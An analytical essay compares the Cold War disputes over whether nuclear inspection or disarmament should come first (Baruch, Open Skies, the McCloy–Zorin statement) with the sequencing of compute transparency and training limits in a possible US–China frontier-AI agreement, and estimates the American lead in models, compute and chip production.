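# Verification First or Limits First: Which Side the Leading AI Power and Its Rivals Would Take

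## Who wanted inspection first and who wanted disarmament first, 1946–1962

Between 1946 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated, with long interruptions, over abolishing nuclear weapons and reducing their armed forces. Both governments said they wanted both, but they disagreed about the order of the steps. The United States, which had the only atomic bombs until 1949 and the larger arsenal afterwards, generally wanted inspectors at work before anyone gave up weapons. The Soviet Union generally wanted bans or cuts first, and said that inspection before disarmament was espionage.

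The same question of order would arise in an agreement to restrict frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day. States would have to disclose something about their advanced chips and data centres and accept some limit on training models, and they would have to agree on which comes first. No states are negotiating such an agreement, so any answer is a conditional forecast. The early Cold War left a long written record of a leading power and its rival arguing over a similar sequence.

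*Verification-first* is the position that inspection or disclosure must be working before any limit takes effect. *Limits-first* is the position that states must agree on bans or cuts, and begin them, before they admit intrusive inspection. In 1961 the two governments agreed on a position between these, that control should accompany each step of disarmament.

### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply, 1946

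On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented his government's offer in the speech known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, starting with the raw material, and would license and inspect the rest. States would first agree on a system of control, put it "into effective operation" and set punishments for violators. Only then would the manufacture of bombs stop, the United States dispose of its existing bombs, and the Authority receive full information on how to produce atomic energy.

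This order determined what each side would reveal and when. One of the Authority's earliest tasks would have been a complete survey of the world's uranium and thorium, with free access for its staff, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign prospectors early. The United States would have revealed its secrets more slowly. Baruch offered enough information during the talks to make his proposals intelligible, and further disclosures only after ratification. He left the timing of the stages to the Authority's charter and named no date for the end of the American stockpile.

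Baruch argued that mere promises to renounce weapons had failed before, and that a country about to give up "winning weapons" needed more than words to reassure it. He also insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate in the Security Council.

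Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, submitted a draft convention that put disarmament before inspection. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986), a compilation from a Moscow state publisher, includes the text. The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, prohibit their production and storage, and destroy all stocks, finished or unfinished, within three months of the convention's entry into force. In practice this deadline bound only the United States, the one country with a stockpile. Each state would have six months to pass its own laws against violators. The articles provided for no inspectors and no international authority, and the convention would take effect only after approval by the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

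American negotiators rejected the draft because it contained no system of control. Potyarkin and Kortunov call that a far-fetched pretext and blame Washington for every later failure too, but the documents they list are more useful than their commentary. In June 1947 the Soviet Union submitted detailed proposals for atomic energy controls. In 1948 it proposed that prohibition and control begin simultaneously, and that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their forces by a third within a year. In 1952 it offered permanent control where it had earlier spoken of periodic control. The Soviet government had thus stopped proposing a ban without inspectors within a year of Gromyko's speech, though it continued to dispute when inspectors should start and what they could look at.

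It is uncertain how far these texts show what either government would have signed. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, notes in its introduction that Stalin and Molotov paid careful attention to the Soviet position at the United Nations without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Because a proposal can be meant for an audience, the record of 1946–1962 is better evidence of what each side found it convenient to demand than of what it would have settled for.

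### Control posts and Open Skies, 1955–1957

By 1955 both countries had tested hydrogen weapons. On 10 May of that year the Soviet delegation to a United Nations subcommittee in London proposed a new plan, which, according to Potyarkin and Kortunov, took account of an earlier Anglo-French one. In it the Soviet Union unexpectedly admitted that a state could evade international control and make atomic and hydrogen weapons in secret. It also offered to accept control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main highways and airfields, where observers could give warning of a surprise attack.

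These posts would have put foreign observers on Soviet soil at an early stage, so the dispute was not simply between American inspectors and Soviet secrecy. But the observers would have watched traffic, which could show them that an army was massing but little about how many bombs were in a depot or what a factory made. Other parts of the plan kept to the older Soviet order of limits before inspection. Among its first measures was a pledge by the nuclear powers to stop testing, with no safeguards attached.

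At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. He presented the scheme, soon called Open Skies, as a practical step the two countries could take immediately and as the beginning of a comprehensive system of inspection and disarmament. It was the plainest case of verification-first among the American proposals of the period, because it required no cuts in forces and left those to a later negotiation.

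Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, answered the same day by repeating the offer of control posts. In August the Americans submitted an outline of how the flights would work, and in early October they offered to extend the inspection to other countries, including American bases overseas. On 11 October Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that he would accept the Soviet proposal for ground posts if the Soviet Union also accepted the flights. The Soviet Union continued to refuse them.

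Two years later, each side made an offer that departed from its usual position. A Soviet paper of 30 April 1957 proposed initial inspection zones in Europe and across the far north. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's chief disarmament negotiator, accepted the idea of zones but objected strongly to the proposed boundaries. In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation*, a reply to his Soviet counterpart Valerian Zorin, he complained that the northern zone covered 77 percent of the United States, including its nuclear test sites and many large air bases, but 32 percent of Soviet territory, in an area that was relatively undeveloped and lightly garrisoned.

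The United States made an exception to its inspection-first position for nuclear tests. Stassen was prepared to consider a ten-month halt that would begin on the day a partial agreement took effect, while the parties were still designing and installing the inspection system. But he tied the halt to an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, and there he still wanted inspection first. The inspection system would be in place on 1 March 1959, and production would stop a month later or as soon afterwards as possible.

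Stassen's memorandum also contains the clearest early statement of a problem that would dominate the talks of 1961. The Soviet Union had proposed that both sides cut their armaments by 15 percent, with only partial inspection during the reduction. Stassen replied that under those conditions nobody could know what 15 percent represented, since the United States did not know how many weapons the Soviet Union had. He suggested that the two sides exchange lists of specific weapons and deliver those weapons to internationally supervised depots. Inspectors could count the weapons delivered without knowing the total, but they still could not tell how many each side had kept.

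### From the surprise-attack conference to the Ten-Nation Committee, 1958–1960

Late in 1958, experts from both alliances met in Geneva to study safeguards against surprise attack. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an official digest of American records for 1958–1960, reports technical progress at the conference and Soviet resistance to any inspection of military sites. By the time the talks stopped in January 1959, the Western delegations had concluded that the Soviets would not discuss inspection separately from disarmament.

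George Kistiakowsky, a science adviser to Eisenhower, wrote to the president that no inspection system could keep track of submarines that carried missiles, so actual nuclear disarmament would be a better answer to surprise attack than inspection. This view was in tension with his own government's position. His reasons were technical and had nothing to do with espionage, but his conclusion matched part of the Soviet case, that observing weapons without removing them may add little safety.

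In September 1959 both sides proposed much larger schemes. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, presented a three-stage plan for controlled disarmament whose first stage was mainly preparatory. The Soviet government proposed general and complete disarmament, meaning the abolition of national armed forces beyond what a state needs for internal order. A Ten-Nation Committee, with five states from each alliance, began discussing these plans in Geneva on 15 March 1960. Western governments stressed control and inspection, on which the Soviet plan was vague. Soviet negotiators wanted a commitment to the whole programme and broke off the talks in June.

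### The McCloy–Zorin statement, 1961

To restart the talks, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, met Zorin in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September 1961. They were trying to agree on principles for a future negotiation. The State Department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30* informed American embassies that the Soviets ended the first round suspecting that the United States wanted to shift attention from complete disarmament to isolated measures involving "control over armaments". Soviet negotiators accepted control over disarmament, which meant checking that a state had destroyed what it promised to destroy, but they refused control over armaments, which meant examining the weapons that a state was still entitled to keep.

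Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, explained the refusal to McCloy in person on 27 July. Usachev and Sukhodrev (1961) recorded his reasoning in *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*. If states set up monitoring everywhere before they began to disarm, the monitoring during that period would be "nothing other than intelligence". The Americans would see what the Soviet Union had, and that might tempt them to abandon disarmament altogether. He therefore wanted each stage of disarmament to have its own monitoring, limited to the obligations of that stage. Once armies and weapons were gone, inspectors could go anywhere, because there would be nothing left to spy on.

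In the same conversation, Khrushchev repeated the 1955 offer to allow inspectors at rail junctions, highways, ports and airfields. He excluded missiles and missile bases from the offer as long as the United States kept bases on foreign territory.

The American side had been thinking about stages too. In a note of mid-1961 that the State Department later published, an official suggested to McCloy that the degree of international control should be proportioned to the steps of disarmament. So the two governments could agree on wording, and on 20 September Zorin and Stevenson (1961), in *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, reported eight principles to the General Assembly. (Adlai Stevenson was the American ambassador to the United Nations.) Three of them deal with sequence:

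- Under the fourth principle, disarmament proceeds by stages with time limits. States move to the next stage only after a review has found that they have carried out every measure of the previous one, that inspectors have verified this, and that any further verification arrangements are, "when appropriate, ready to operate".
- The fifth principle requires balance, so that no state gains a military advantage at any stage.
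- The sixth principle puts all measures under strict international control "from beginning to end". The extent of control depends on what verification of each stage's measures requires, and inspectors have access without veto to all places "as necessary".

Each government could find support for its position in this text. The United States could point to the language about having arrangements ready before a new stage began, and the Soviet Union could point to the language about control growing only as fast as the disarmament it accompanied. The words "as necessary" left their main disagreement unresolved.

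The American draft of the sixth principle had one more sentence, which called for verifying both that states had made the agreed cuts and that the forces and arms they retained did not exceed agreed levels at any stage. Zorin accepted the American draft except for this sentence.

Suppose a state declares 100 missiles and burns 20 of them in front of inspectors. The issue at stake was whether the inspectors would then be allowed to count the remaining 80.

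The Americans said yes, because watching missiles burn reveals little about how many remain. If the state had 100 missiles, it has 80 left, but if it had 150, it has 130 left, which is more than it claimed to own in the first place. Inspectors see the same 20 missiles burn in both cases. Counting the missiles at declared sites would not settle the matter either, since the other 50 could be elsewhere. The demand for a count therefore leads to a demand for access to undeclared sites.

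The Soviet negotiators said no because the count would reveal where the remaining missiles were. If inspectors count 80 missiles, their governments get a list of 80 targets just after the state has destroyed a fifth of its force. The locations are *collateral information*, meaning what an inspector learns beyond whether a state kept the rule. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961) records Zorin's warning that control that went beyond the disarmament measures became intelligence collection. McCloy acknowledged that inspection could cause problems for both countries but saw no reason to give up authentic verification.

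Khrushchev had hinted at one solution. He preferred to begin by destroying all missiles, launch pads, aircraft and submarines that could carry nuclear weapons, because bombs are easy to hide but useless without a means of delivery. If the limit is zero, no permitted missiles remain for anyone to count or target. A hidden stock would still be a danger, however, especially to a state that had destroyed its whole force.

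In a cable of 18 September, *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and his colleague Arthur Dean advised Kennedy to delete the disputed sentence and restate the American position in a letter. They argued that a refusal, after Moscow had accepted so much American language, would look like a pretext for avoiding agreement. They also wanted officials to warn the press that disarmament was not imminent. On 20 September, the date of the joint statement, McCloy wrote to Zorin that the United States would continue to insist on verifying retained forces. Zorin replied the same day that the Soviet Union favoured control over disarmament but opposed control over armaments. The two governments had agreed that control should accompany each step of disarmament, but their letters recorded that they disagreed about what it should cover.

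In the spring of 1962 the Soviet Union and the United States both turned the principles into draft treaties. The Soviet draft of 15 March would have abolished all means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, with inspectors checking what states destroyed. The American outline of 18 April would have begun with a 30 percent cut in major armaments and suggested that inspectors check retained arms in a gradually increasing number of zones.

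## What compute transparency and training limits would consist of

The chips in an AI data centre can train a new model, run an old one for customers or simulate the weather, whereas the missiles that American negotiators wanted to count in 1961 had only one use. An agreement on frontier AI would probably leave most chips in place and restrict how their owners use them. Inspectors would therefore spend much of their time examining equipment that a state was entitled to keep. Zorin refused this kind of inspection in 1961, calling it control over armaments.

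*Compute transparency* means telling other states how many advanced AI chips there are, where they are and what they are used for. A *training limit* is an agreed restriction on training, the long computation that produces a model. Running a finished model to answer requests is called *inference* and uses the same chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computer performs, counted in FLOP.

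### Six degrees of compute transparency

A list of data centres, with their locations and capacities, discloses the least. Other states can check much of it with *national technical means*, a state's own instruments for watching another from outside, such as satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chips that many proposals use as a unit of computing capacity. It also reports that the research group Epoch AI located sites holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with its own satellites and agents should do better.

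A rival could use such a list to choose targets. The Soviet Union had the same worry about counting missiles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, suggests that states could accept this risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A chip inventory adds quantities and types. The most detailed version is in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have each state register every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give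 the location, type, number and interconnections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Other states could then calculate the most computing those chips could do, and hence how large a model the state could train if it left the agreement.

Inventories of new chips are easier to check than inventories of chips already in use. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the memory they need, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible today to track each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Scher and colleagues expect that governments could fairly easily find groups of 10,000 chips already in use, are unsure about groups of 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

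*Location verification* is a technical check that a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be. It would show that a registered chip had not moved abroad, but not what the chip was doing. If the check confirmed only the country, a rival would learn little beyond the inventory, whereas a precise position would reveal individual sites. A state that buys chips from a rival's companies may also suspect that the function does more than report a position, which could affect how China would respond to it. Scher and colleagues include location verification in their list of what governments should start researching.

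Monitoring power and networks gives some evidence of what the chips are doing. Sensors record the electricity chips draw, and devices on the cables record the data they exchange. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than inference, so network traffic helps to tell the two apart. Baker and colleagues think that power readings may distinguish developing a model from deploying it, but that they are too coarse to show whether a particular kind of development broke a rule. To show that, analysts would have to compare detailed measurements with the work the operator had declared and look for computing the declarations don't explain.

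A rival could learn from power readings when large runs start and stop. Network devices put more valuable secrets at risk because they copy the data itself. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that both sides vet the devices and analyse the records on secure computers that can release only a small amount of information, such as a verdict on compliance.

This kind of monitoring is still at the research stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses how to recognise a chip's work from physical signals, using measurements from an NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) addresses the same problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's network traffic in a form both sides could trust, but the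 design is only schematic. The gateway would provide raw evidence of what the chips did, and the two sides would still have to determine whether that work was allowed.

*Workload attestation* is a tamper-resistant record of what kind of computation a chip ran that does not reveal the computation's content. A chip might sign a certificate that it had produced a certain model from certain code and data. In principle this gives the most precise answer while revealing the fewest secrets, since the other side might receive only a yes or a no. But if the security failed, a rival could obtain the model itself.

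Several chip designers, including NVIDIA and the Chinese company Huawei, have built or announced the security features that attestation would need. The UK AI Security Institute has already used some of them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the current or next generation of chips could withstand a determined state. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD. A later survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), still rates cryptographic proofs of training and tamper-proof monitoring processors as needing research and development.

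*On-site inspection*, meaning visits by foreign or international inspectors, exposes the most. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with the register, check that machines are off and see whether anyone has tampered with a sensor. They also see the building's layout, equipment and security arrangements. They cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, so they would also need records or code to check a training limit. States have long experience with such visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, supplements its inspectors with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

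Inspection, the most intrusive method, is thus available now, while attestation, which is designed to reveal the least, is not. A verification-first agreement concluded today would therefore have to begin with foreign inspectors in data centres, the kind of access that Khrushchev called intelligence. Waiting for attestation would postpone the limits by years.

### Five kinds of training limit

The table lists training limits from mildest to most severe, with the transparency each would need. It does not show which state would gain from each limit.

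| Training limit | What a state gives up | What others need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | Secrecy about when it trains a large model | Declarations, with power monitoring to confirm them |
| Cap on one run | Models that take more computation than the cap | Chip inventories and evidence of what the chips did |
| Limit on chip stocks | Growth in its total computing capacity | Inventories, factory monitoring and supervised destruction |
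| Limit on the rate of AI-driven AI research | Speed in improving its own models | The tasks that its models perform, and interviews with staff |
| Halt | All new frontier models | A search for undeclared sites, and proof that known chips are off or only run old models |

A requirement to give notice of a training run barely counts as a limit, since a state may proceed once it has given notice. The requirement's main use is to get governments used to reporting.

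A cap on one run restricts the size of a model's training directly, but negotiators would have to define a run. Scher and colleagues set three thresholds:

- They would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded this by mid-2025.
- They would ban further training of a model that predates the agreement if the extra training takes more than 10^23 FLOP.
- For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would require the developer to report all its code and data in advance and to obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country's inspectors could refuse.

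Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses. They chose low ones because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

Limiting chip stocks most closely resembles the arms cuts of the 1950s. Inspectors could count chips and watch their destruction without asking what anyone had computed on them. The limit would also lengthen the time needed for *breakout*, which is leaving an agreement and resuming the forbidden activity before others can respond. For this reason, the MIRI draft would let its governing council restrict yearly chip production. But fewer chips would also mean less inference, including for uses nobody objects to.

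A fixed cap on computation limits capability less as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^22 a little over four years from now, and the draft would no longer require anyone to report it. They would therefore also restrict which subjects researchers may study, though not how fast they work. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, which they think is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

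That reasoning weakens when AI systems do the research. An AI system that designs better training methods is running inference, and its owner's other models may be running inference for ordinary customers on similar chips. To limit the rate of such research, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on, which is more sensitive than how much compute they used. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. They thought the problem was manageable because the models of August 2025 did not seem obviously capable of advancing AI very much. That assessment is now more than a year old, and they warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved.

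A halt could take two forms, which would require different degrees of transparency. If states stopped training but continued to run existing models, inspectors would have to distinguish the two activities at every large site. If states switched the chips off, inspectors would only need to confirm that the chips had no power, and would learn almost nothing about how anyone had used them. Khrushchev's proposal to abolish all missiles at once had the same advantage. Under either form of halt, inspectors would still have to search for undeclared sites.

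### Checking a cap on one training run

Consider a data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40 percent of this speed, a figure that engineers call utilisation. The run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Its size is the product of the four numbers:

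100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The cap determines how many of these numbers an inspector must learn. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run are enough, because even perfect utilisation would give only 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The operator can keep the true utilisation secret. Under a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the run is still legal, but the inspector can confirm this only by verifying that utilisation stayed below about 64 percent, which requires sensors or attestation.

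Under the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, counting chips would do very little to show whether a state was complying. This data centre could pass that threshold in less than three hours at full speed, or about seven hours at 40 percent utilisation. The inspector would have to monitor almost continuously what kind of work the chips were doing. The lower a cap is relative to the hardware states keep, the more intrusive the transparency must be.

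The four numbers also differ in what they tell a rival:

- The number of chips shows the state's capacity, both for the permitted work and for breakout.
- The speed of a chip on the open market is public. For a chip that a state designs for itself, it shows how far the domestic industry has come.
- Utilisation shows how well the developer's engineers run a large cluster, which companies have commercial reasons to hide.
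- The duration suggests when a new model will be ready.

Together they give the size of the next model before its release.

Inspectors need more than these four numbers to apply a cap to each run. The calculation measures the work of a whole data centre, which might have trained one model in those 90 days, or three smaller ones, or spent half the time serving customers. Inspectors therefore also need evidence of where one run ended and another began. They need the number format too, because an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The MIRI draft accounts for this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

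### When the technology could be ready

Two reports of July 2025 assessed whether states could verify such rules. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but could after five years of serious effort. The report uses five years as a period for comparison, and says elsewhere that a few years might suffice. One scheme it describes would need special verification hardware in data centres, and a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run tests without exposing secrets.

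Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to detect violations. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps and sensors. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle cover all large-scale computing on its own, so one could catch violations that another missed.

Baker and colleagues give conditions for readiness in the main text of their paper, but no date. The technical methods will probably remain open to circumvention until researchers solve a list of problems and outside experts test the solutions by trying to break them. The methods that depend on people need little preparation, because building a frontier model takes a large staff. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues are unsure how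 well these methods would work against a state that vets its staff closely, and note that AI could reduce the number of people involved.

Precise monitoring might need one sensor or network tap for every data-centre chip, which would mean manufacturing and installing millions of devices. If the chips themselves turned out to be insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

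Scher and colleagues are more optimistic in believing that their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, although they too expect secure monitoring inside chips to take another two to five years. This is mainly because they would ask more of states. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work and that verification has to protect those secrets. The MIRI draft would give inspectors continuous access to the chips, with some allowance for sensitive facilities, and would require operators to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not establish. As of the technical papers of 2026, a state could have verification now if it accepted inspectors or idle chips, but would otherwise have to wait.

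### The order of steps in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues also sketch a path to their treaty, which they describe as hypothetical, not a recommendation. It begins with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, limited disclosures about chips, and research on verification. In the second stage, the two governments exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres, and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the ban on large runs while testing methods to check how chips are used, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. Two later stages cover safety research during the halt and the eventual development of superintelligence.

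This path is broadly verification-first, since it puts two stages of disclosure before any negotiated limit, but the treaty text is less strict about the order. It gives states 120 days after entry into force to find their chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, but its article on training contains no such delay. The ban could therefore apply for up to four months before anyone had a complete inventory to check it against. The earlier disclosures and trials would narrow this gap only if both states had taken part.

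## Who leads in AI, by what measure and by how much

Applying a Cold War argument to AI requires identifying a *leader* and a *laggard*, the states ahead and behind in the capability that an agreement would restrict. In 1946 the leader was obvious because only the United States had atomic bombs. In AI, the leader depends on the measure. In late 2026 the United States is ahead of China by several months in the quality of its best models, by about seven to one in installed computing power, and by an even larger ratio in chip production. China has more electricity. The gap in models has widened and narrowed since 2023, while the gap in chip production will probably grow.

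### The quality of the best models

Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score. In its data, which run to December 2025, every top-scoring model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The American government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar figure in spring 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the best public American models (CAISI 2026). CAISI estimated each model's ability with a method that psychologists developed for exams, in which the chance of solving a problem depends on the difference between the model's ability and the problem's difficulty. Every 200 points on its scale triple the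 odds of solving a given problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12, times as high.

The size of the gap depends on which tests are used. On the tests that DeepSeek selected, its model looked only about two months behind. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored 96 percent on one university mathematics competition, but on a programming test that CAISI had never published, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 percent. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two governments in the contest, though it committed to its list of tests in advance.

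Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also puts the lead at eight months. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire uses the figure to argue for tighter export controls on chips.

Two other estimates cover open models, which anyone can download, rather than China's models as a whole. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Many leading open models are Chinese, but this comparison leaves out any strong closed models that Chinese companies have. In July the UK AI Security Institute placed two Chinese open models four to seven months behind, on cyber tasks only. Open models may also become a worse guide to China's abilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from an American developer that competes with Chinese ones, reports that Chinese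 companies seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed.

By autumn, published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models conflicted. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 3 percent on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gave scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and suggested that the lag might reach nine months.

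Both readings can be accurate. A percentage on one test and a lag in time measure different things, and a test that two models mostly pass separates them less than a harder one does. Artificial Analysis had also recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Rankings also change with each release. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

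Most of this evidence fits a lag of about six to nine months in late 2026, but that estimate applies only to models that outsiders can test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April, and Chinese developers may also hold models back. Governments negotiating an agreement would worry most about the models that outsiders can't test.

### Installed computing power

About 72 percent of the AI computing power that chipmakers have delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives these estimates, which date from October 2026 and rely on customs records.

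China's share is less certain than that of the United States. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because little information about them is public. Even if China's share were twice the estimate, the United States would still have more than three times as much computing power as China.

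These shares are based on where chips are located, but the people who can use them may be in other countries. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including chips they kept abroad. Chinese companies have rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, although the American government tightened its rules on this in the autumn of 2026. A register that listed chips by country would count these rented chips under the host country.

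For a cap on one training run, the largest single sites matter more than national totals. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that draws 170 megawatts and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that the largest American site, at New Carlisle, draws about 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee draws 946. Horinger uses 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2 but provides only 7 percent as much computing power, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. China may have larger sites than Horinger, since Epoch AI estimates that its list covers about 45 percent of the world's capacity, and most of the listed sites are American.

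Yet Horinger could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a 90-day run at 40 percent utilisation, nearly as much as the 100,000-chip data centre in the worked example. China's shortage therefore limits how many large runs, experiments and customers its companies can handle at once more than it limits their ability to attempt a single large run.

### Capacity to make chips

The American lead is widest in chip production. In a report updated in September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and NVIDIA 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of NVIDIA's 23 million. At the high end of the estimate's range, it would be 6 percent.

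Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Chinese factories make little of it, so Huawei has relied partly on South Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of NVIDIA's through 2028.

McGuire's figure for 2026 is lower, at about 2 percent, because he compares China with all American firms, not just NVIDIA. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, another American company, shipped TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to produce all year.

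The United States depends on other countries for this lead, because its companies need TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture the chips they design. In 1946 the United States could offer to close its own bomb factories, but a limit on chip production would need the consent of Taiwan and of the countries that supply chipmaking machines and memory chips.

### Electricity and speed of construction

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and Anthropic, which otherwise stresses American strengths, lists cheap and abundant energy among China's advantages. So far this has not given China larger AI data centres than the United States. At Horinger, in China, builders began clearing land in October 2023 and opened the first AI building in June 2025, and the site reached 170 megawatts in August 2026. A typical building there took about two years from the start of work on its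 shell to full operation. In the United States, Colossus 1 doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in under six months, between September 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

One Chinese site is weak evidence about a whole country, and a shortage of chips may explain Horinger's pace just as well as slow construction would. Electricity would matter more if chips became plentiful. In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, one contributor argued that China could overtake the United States after 2030, when it might have mastered advanced chip-making and American companies would be running short of power. This is one person's opinion, but Epoch AI also thinks China will probably not have its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits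 on chips, until after 2030.

### Why the gaps move in different directions

The AI chips sold each quarter add about 2.5 times as much computing power as those sold a year earlier. If China's share of production stays small, the absolute gap between the United States and China will grow quickly, though policy could change this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of NVIDIA's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of installed computing power will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031.

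Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones because following takes less compute than leading. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. It estimates that Grok 4, an American model released four months earlier, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 100 times as much, though it labels this number speculative. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, and Grok 4 scored 147.

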